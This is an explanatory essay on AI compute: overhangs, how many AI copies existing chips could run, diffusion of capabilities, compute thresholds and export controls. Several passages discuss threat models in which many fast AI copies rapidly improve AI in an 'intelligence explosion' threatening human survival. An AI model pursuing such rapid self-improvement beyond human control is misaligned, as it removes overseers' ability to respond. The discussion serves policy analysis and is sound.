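H100-equivalents are also a poor guide to this kind of work because a chip's peak speed can understate how many agents it can serve. On Epoch's index of agent capacity, a GB300 matches eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, although its advantage in peak speed is far smaller. On this index, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the agent capacity and 50 per cent of the 8-bit computing power. The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software, and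 when Epoch tested it with Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Growth should slow because Nvidia's Rubin platform has only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million at human speed. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it quadrupled that each year, it would have 28 million by the end of 2027, and the 6 per cent running copies would be 1.7 million. Each H100-equivalent would have to run about 30 human-speed copies, compared with four in the most favourable row of the table. The forecast relies on much more efficient algorithms and on chips designed only for inference, so it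 assumes a software breakthrough as well as more hardware.

### Spare hardware and better algorithms

One meaning of "overhang", used in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, is hardware that already exists when someone develops the software for powerful AI. Owners could then switch their chips to the new software, so many more powerful systems would probably follow soon after the first. If the software instead arrives while the hardware it needs is still expensive, the first system would cost a great deal to run, and such systems would stay rare for some time.

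A "computing overhang", as described on the forum LessWrong, occurs when new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Suppose a human-level system needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a researcher found a way to run it on 10¹⁴. The same 31 million H100-equivalents could then run 120 million copies instead of 120,000.

LessWrong's example is the linear programming model that better algorithms solved 43,000 times faster. That improvement took 15 years, or about one doubling a year, so it is weak evidence that efficiency can jump suddenly. Software for training a model like GPT-2 improved even more slowly. A thousandfold gain in a few months would be unlike any measured case, although an entirely new method of the kind Byrnes expects might produce one.

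The two kinds of overhang have different causes, so a policy that reduces one may do nothing about the other. Spare hardware builds up when factories make chips before the software to use them exists. Room for better algorithms builds up when researchers overlook them, and it can exist even when every chip is in use.

### From many copies to abrupt change

An overhang leads to abrupt change only if several conditions hold. The first is that running the system takes much less hardware than its developer can access. The hardware used for training almost guarantees some surplus. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If a run of that size lasted 100 days, its hardware performed 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. After training, the same hardware could run 58,000 copies that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 580 that needed 10¹⁷.

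To run millions of copies, a developer would need most of its own chips and many that belong to others. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have run about 700,000 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. But a developer can get access to other companies' chips quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

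The overhang argument also requires that many copies of an AI system achieve much more than a few. Copies of one system share the same knowledge and blind spots, and some work has to happen in order. More copies would not shorten an experiment that takes a month. Bloom and colleagues found that chip research needs ever more researchers to keep the same pace, which is another reason to expect that a million copies would not work a million times as fast as one.

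Finally, the change must come faster than people can respond. AI Impacts says only that an overhang might amplify the effect of human-level AI. LessWrong suggests that it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, and could threaten human survival. Existing chips make a sudden increase in the number of copies plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those copies could improve AI quickly or what they would do.

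### The case for building AI sooner

Some people concluded that building powerful AI early would be safer. They reasoned that if the smartest systems always needed most of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could release thousands of fast copies at once, and society would have time to adapt. Delay would let chips accumulate. At 2.6-fold growth a year, waiting three years would multiply the number of possible copies by about 18, from 12 million to more than 200 million at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

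Byrnes replies that if one gaming card is enough for a human-level system, the overhang already exists and hurrying gains nothing. At his bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, present AI chips could run 120 million copies, not counting gaming cards. Three more years would raise that to about 2 billion, but 120 million would already be enough for most of the dangers people worry about. His reply is weaker if a copy needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The number would then grow from 120,000 to about 2 million over the same three years, and starting earlier might make the change noticeably more gradual.

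Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give other replies in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which its effects grow very quickly, as they did when humans evolved from other apes. An AI that used much of the world's computing power might then discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there could be a thousand systems thinking thousands of times faster than humans. Using all the hardware early would therefore not prevent an overhang in LessWrong's sense, and could even help create one, because the first systems would be the least efficient.

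Comparing a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city with a person who uses as much as a large light bulb overstates how much more efficient AI could become, because a data centre serves a huge number of users. One copy of an AI running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 2.5 H100s, which draw about 1,750 watts, or perhaps 3,500 with the rest of the data centre's equipment. The higher figure is about 175 times the brain's 20 watts, which still leaves a great deal of room for improvement.

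Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that as soon as training ends, a developer can use the same hardware to run copies of the system. This is their strongest reply, because it applies even if developers use every chip in the world for training.

They also doubt that a steady series of smarter systems would help people learn to make AI safe. They think developers grow AI systems without understanding them, and that learning to give those systems reliable goals takes work that has to be done step by step. Someone who thinks researchers learn mainly by studying powerful systems would disagree, because gradual progress would give researchers more to study before the most dangerous systems arrived.

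Their remaining objection is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This casts doubt on his reasons, but the argument could be sound even if he did not believe it.

His actions do illustrate a better objection, that progress in AI leads companies to make more chips. After ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. By 2026 annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion. Few investors would have paid for this without impressive models, so building AI sooner also causes the hardware to be built earlier.

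The 18-fold increase from a three-year delay therefore assumes that chip production would keep accelerating while AI progress stopped. If production stayed at its level in the second quarter of 2026, about 6.3 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the stock would grow from 31 million to 107 million in three years, or 3.4-fold. The increase would be larger if the same money bought better chips. Production might also keep growing for a while, since companies use many AI chips for purposes other than frontier models. A delay would still increase the overhang, but probably by much less than if the present trend continued.

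### Idle, inefficient and movable capacity

There could be a hardware overhang even though AI chips were in such short supply in 2026 that rental prices rose. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This shortage shows that few chips are idle, but not that they are running efficiently or doing the most valuable work they could.

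Installed chips have a little idle capacity. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The other 20 to 40 per cent would amount to 6 to 12 million H100-equivalents if all of it were usable, enough for 2.5 to 5 million copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but much of it is not, because operators have to repair machines and keep some free for busy periods. Millions of other chips are awaiting installation at any time, but their buyers already have plans for them.

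Better software could get more work from chips that are already busy. The Kimi K3 test suggests it could double a GB300's output, and Fu's low utilisation figures suggest training could run up to five times as fast. These gains come from running the same model more efficiently. A model that needed fewer operations or less memory could bring larger gains. This is the overhang LessWrong describes, and nobody can measure it until someone finds the better method.

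Most of the capacity that a new system could use is already doing other work. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the five largest frontier developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38 per cent of the chips then running if chips take one quarter to install, and 51 per cent if they take two. The rest were used to run other companies' models, select advertisements and social media posts, or do other work for cloud customers. Even within OpenAI, about half the computing power used in 2025 went to research and training.

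Whether owners would move this capacity depends on what a copy earns. Suppose a copy does work worth $30 an hour. If it needs 2.5 H100s, its operator could pay up to $12 an hour per chip, three to five times the 2026 rental prices, and outbid many present users. If it needs 250, the operator could pay only 12 cents per chip and would get almost none. AI Impacts' definition covers hardware that owners can divert, so an overhang can exist even when chips are sold out. It probably exists in 2026 if a human-level system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, and it does not if the system needs 10¹⁷.

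The share of hardware in other uses may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Frontier models would then use most of the world's AI chips, as people who favoured building AI early wanted. But the two companies could replace an old model with a much more capable one on nearly all of those chips without outbidding anyone.

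## Who gains access as computing gets cheaper

Cheaper computing lets more people build a given AI system, but it also lets the richest developers build a better one. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Who benefits most depends largely on how much the better system is worth.

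### The access and performance effects

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, and a fixed budget buys more performance.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. The cost of matching the result falls 4.2-fold a year:

cost after three years = $100 million / 4.2³ = $100 million / 74 ≈ $1.4 million

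The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and it makes a large difference to the answer.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Years until the cost is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | $36 million | 34 |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | $4.6 million | 11 |
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | $1.4 million | 8 |
| 6-fold | 8.4-fold | $170,000 | 5 |

At the middle rates, a medium-sized company could afford the run in about three years and an individual in about a decade. The last part of the fall in cost would probably take longer than the table shows, because some of the best methods save less compute in small training runs. The costs exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

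If the original developer spent another $100 million three years later, it would get 74 times as much effective compute. If it also raised its spending 3.6-fold a year, to $4.7 billion, it would get about 3,500 times as much. Large investors therefore tend to reach each new capability before everyone else does.

Pilz and colleagues describe cases where this lead matters less. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment gained almost nothing and smaller developers could catch up. The lead matters more in trading or litigation, where being slightly better than an opponent can decide who wins. A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for example by building its model into software those customers already use.

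### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that the leaders' advantage will shrink. A "meek" model is one that someone trains or runs on a small budget. The argument starts from a scaling law of the same form as the one fitted to Transformers, in which loss falls as training compute C rises:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

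No model can reduce its loss below 1.7. Multiplying compute by ten removes only about 30 per cent of the loss above that level, so each further improvement of the same size takes more compute.

Someone with a constant $1,000 starts with about 10²⁰ operations. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so this person's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leading developer starts from the same point but also increases spending 3.57-fold a year, for total growth of 14-fold. After t years, the difference in their losses is:

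gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is the removable part of the loss at the start. The gap grows at first because the leader improves faster, then shrinks because the leader has little error left to remove. It is widest at:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The table gives more values for the gap. Its last column shows how much text an ideal observer must see to pick the better model with a 5 per cent chance of error, calculated with a formula from the paper. This observer knows the probability each model gave to every token.

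| Years | Leader's spending on a run | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 220 |

By the tenth year, the leader spends 340,000 times as much for a fairly small absolute difference. But the cheap model still has about seven times as much removable error, and an ideal observer could tell the two apart within a couple of sentences. The projection for the twentieth year is purely theoretical, since the leader would be spending roughly the output of the world economy. Gundlach and colleagues find that the convergence doesn't depend on such spending, because stopping the growth in investment after five years has little effect on the gap.

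They therefore agree with Pilz and colleagues that leaders will have far more effective compute, but disagree about whether the extra compute will still bring any important gains.

A small difference in loss can matter a great deal in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, the first completes a 32-step task 19 per cent of the time and the second 72 per cent, assuming that any mistake makes the task fail. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern when they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need more correct answers in a row.

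### What would refute the forecast

The forecast assumes that all developers can use the same algorithms and that their models learn from the same kind of human text. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods, so a small developer may not get the full 2.8-fold yearly gain. Models also increasingly learn by trial and error or from text that other models generate. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their results hold for such training, because a model could keep acquiring skills that no amount of human text would teach. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a developer with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead.

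The timing depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older version of the law, the gap would peak after about nine years instead of three. The general idea could therefore be right even if the gap had not narrowed by 2024. The evidence against it would be stronger if the gap between the best models and models trained independently on a fixed budget kept widening for a decade, on tests with room for improvement. Distilled models would not be a fair comparison because they are not trained independently.

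The available data don't settle whether cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and found that the gap in MMLU-Pro scores had shrunk considerably by 2025. But when they used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

People who only run models are expected to catch up especially fast. If the price of a given capability falls ninefold a year, a user with a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times as large each year. Training a model that size takes about 81 times as much compute, because the training data grows with the model. Better training methods raise the yearly growth to about 227-fold, compared with 14-fold for the leader.

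This result depends heavily on the price trend. By the same formula, the user catches up only if prices fall more than about 2.2-fold a year. Zhu's market-wide estimate was only 1.7-fold, which gives about 8-fold growth in effective training compute, so the user falls further behind. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell about fivefold or more among the models that were cheapest for their scores. Convergence is therefore much more plausible for someone who always switches to the best bargain than for an ordinary customer. In 2026, gaming GPU owners were still lagging the frontier by a steady 11 months or so.

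### Paying for each task

Two people with the same model can get very different results if one can pay for more computation per task, which lets the model reason for longer, try several solutions or work for days as an agent. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal that extra computation when a model is used can replace computation in training, one for one. On that assumption, using 100 times the compute on an answer is like using a model trained with 100 times the compute, which halves the removable error.

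Returns diminish here too, so they argue their conclusion still holds. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over millions of users, while someone has to pay for the computation in every task. AISI's simulated network attack, for example, allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt. At $5 per million tokens, one attempt could cost $500. A bank could easily justify that to find a serious flaw in its systems, but few individuals could pay it regularly.

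AI developers are spending heavily on computing for research and customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple the amount for 2025. This spending hardly affects everyday questions, because they need so little computation. For long, valuable projects, ability to pay may matter more and more, even if everyone can use the same models.

### Who holds the computing power

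Governments and universities have gained a great deal of computing power but have still fallen behind companies. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while that of companies' systems grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, performance grows about 47-fold in six years for public systems and about 390-fold for private ones. Companies' share of total performance rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The largest public system, El Capitan in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

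The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the real private share may be even higher. The cost of competing has also risen. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware in 2025, compared with about $200 million for Summit, one of the leading systems in 2019.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

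Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing capacity. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to 8 or 9 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share at about 15 per cent in March 2025 and the United States' at 75 per cent. Those figures are based on where supercomputers are located, in an incomplete sample, whereas the 5 per cent figure is based on the nationality of the chips' owners.

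Companies can rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the largest users by renting nearly all of their computing power, so a newcomer with enough money could do the same. But the newcomer would depend on cloud companies that may also be competitors, and these companies can refuse customers. Amazon did so in 2021, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol.

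Academic researchers rarely have the money for large-scale computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of that year's notable models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs.

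Four H100s running for a month at 40 per cent of their peak perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is a 75th of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so four GPUs could match GPT-3 in 2026 if algorithms had become only about twice as efficient each year since then. But 4 × 10²¹ operations is less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. An academic group can probably build a model that would have been remarkable six years ago, but it cannot run experiments at the scale of the newest models.

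Academics can still do useful research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that 36 per cent of 2025 language-processing papers that stated their number of GPUs used only one or two, down from about 50 per cent in 2020. Some papers from less well-equipped institutions are widely cited. The main thing academics have lost is the ability to check the leading companies' claims by training comparable systems themselves.

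### Training across the internet

People without a data centre could pool their computers, but the main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, each machine works on different data and shares its corrections to the model with the others after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a home connection uploading 60 megabits per second would need about eight days to exchange the corrections for a 671-billion-parameter model once. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 steps needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take more than 5,000 years.

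Developers get around this by communicating less. Each machine can take up to 500 steps on its own before sharing its results, and it can send only the largest corrections, in very few bits. Between exchanges, the machines' copies of the model diverge, which wastes some of their work. Going from one group of machines to eight lowers performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same performance.

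In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, and the software checked whether each contribution improved the model. The result roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scoring 67 per cent on MMLU against Llama's 66. However, each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the project opened training to small companies more than to people at home.

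Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model mostly on consumer GPUs. They divided the model into seven parts, so that no participant had to hold all of it, and compressed the data sent between the parts about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines joined and left while training continued. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a group of H100s in one place.

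The efficiency is impressive, but the network did little computing in total. At 170,000 tokens a second, it performed about 9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about the same as 22 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak. Renting those for 40 days at $2.35 an hour each would cost about $50,000. Volunteers with idle GPUs can avoid that bill, but a group that has to pay its participants would probably do better to rent a server.

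The shortage of participants therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen their training schedule because fewer people took part than planned. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, though their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in roughly five years, but Epoch considers that unlikely this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, a twenty-fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

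Training a model together does not guarantee that everyone can have it afterwards. Avraham and colleagues want to prevent participants from ever obtaining the complete model, so that the network can charge for use of the model and reward those who built it. The fees could pay for larger projects, but outsiders would have less freedom than with a model they could download.

### Training thresholds

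Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. Such rules are practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that large data centres are easy to detect and have few owners.

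The weakness is that a fixed capability needs less compute every year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and algorithms improve threefold a year, someone could reproduce it with fewer than 10²⁵ after:

ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years

The training compute needed to reach a given capability would fall tenfold in 3.3 years if algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, and in 1.3 years if it grew sixfold a year. This could bring a model below the law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Cheaper chips would not, because the threshold is set in operations rather than dollars, but they do let more developers exceed it. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak and $2.35 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $16 million. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, the price will fall to about $6 million in three years. Regulators would then have more companies to supervise, while models as capable as those that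 prompted the law fell below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would catch those models but also many harmless ones. It would still miss some dangerous systems, because some specialised models need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about 10²⁰ operations to train, which a single H100 could perform in three days. They suggest that similar tools could contribute to biological weapons.

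Training over the internet creates another gap. Covenant-72B was trained this way, with no single data centre for an inspector to visit, and took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the European threshold. A threshold is therefore most useful for supervising the newest and largest models, where new dangers are most likely to appear first, but it cannot stop older capabilities from spreading. Gundlach and colleagues call the time before a capability spreads a "governance window", in which the few organisations that have it can study it and prepare safeguards.

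### Export controls

The United States has tried to limit access by country, and since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. To decide which chips to restrict, the government multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The first rule covered only chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections until the government banned those as well.

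Under the rules of early 2025, the best Nvidia chip China could buy was the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best American chip, the B300, was 23.6 times as powerful by the US government's measure. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the sales, which would reduce the B300's advantage to 3.54 times. By their account, the earlier rules limited buyers to performance that unrestricted chips had surpassed in 2020, and the change moves that date to 2024.

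These figures compare single chips, not the computing power of two countries. They also depend on the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, its advantage would be about 15-fold over the H20 and 2.3-fold over the H200. Per dollar, the change narrows the gap only from 5.2-fold to 2.6-fold. None of these comparisons includes memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a model.

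A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them, renting computing power abroad or smuggling in faster ones. DeepSeek reportedly trained competitive models on a few thousand chips with slower connections between them by adapting its software. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls can preserve a lead for long, noting that Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution failed to stop the technology from spreading. But a delay of a few years could matter in AI, and advanced chips are much harder to copy than looms. The same paper estimates Huawei's production capacity at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to about 2 per cent in 2027. Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China could therefore add far more computing power than the country's own factories can supply.

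### Benefits, misuse and withheld capabilities

If access were wide, individuals, universities and small firms would probably find uses that are too small or unprofitable for a big developer, because they have a broader range of interests than a few large companies. Independent researchers can study a model's flaws much more thoroughly if they have its parameters. Wider access also limits the power of the few companies and governments that would otherwise control an important technology.

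The same access helps people who want to attack computer networks, spread disinformation or design biological weapons. The number of people matters here in a different way. Benefits tend to grow with the number of ordinary users, but a catastrophe might require only one malicious user. If one person in a million would misuse a capability and could succeed, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

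1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n

This probability is 0.01 per cent for 100 people and 63 per cent for a million. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a capability can be reasonably safe when only a few laboratories have it and dangerous once it is cheap enough for many people to use.

The danger of wide access depends largely on whether defenders can use the same technology. Software companies with better models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers with older models discover them, so wide access to hacking tools may be tolerable if attackers get the better models late enough. Pilz and colleagues think biology may favour attackers, because even an excellent model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker model helped create. They suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make misuse harder even when the knowledge is widely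 available. For most other capabilities, such as translation or help with schoolwork, restricting access would prevent little harm and deny people large benefits.

Developers' decisions can affect access more than the price of chips does. When a company offers a model over the internet, people can use it without owning special hardware, and the company can charge them, refuse dangerous requests or exclude them. It loses that control once it releases the model's parameters. Developers now withhold some capabilities for safety reasons, so a person with the money and hardware to use a capability may still be unable to get it.

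Withholding a model delays others from getting an equivalent, but falling costs limit the delay. In the example of the $100 million training run, others could build an equivalent for $1.4 million three years later. The delay would be longer if they first had to rediscover the developer's unpublished methods.
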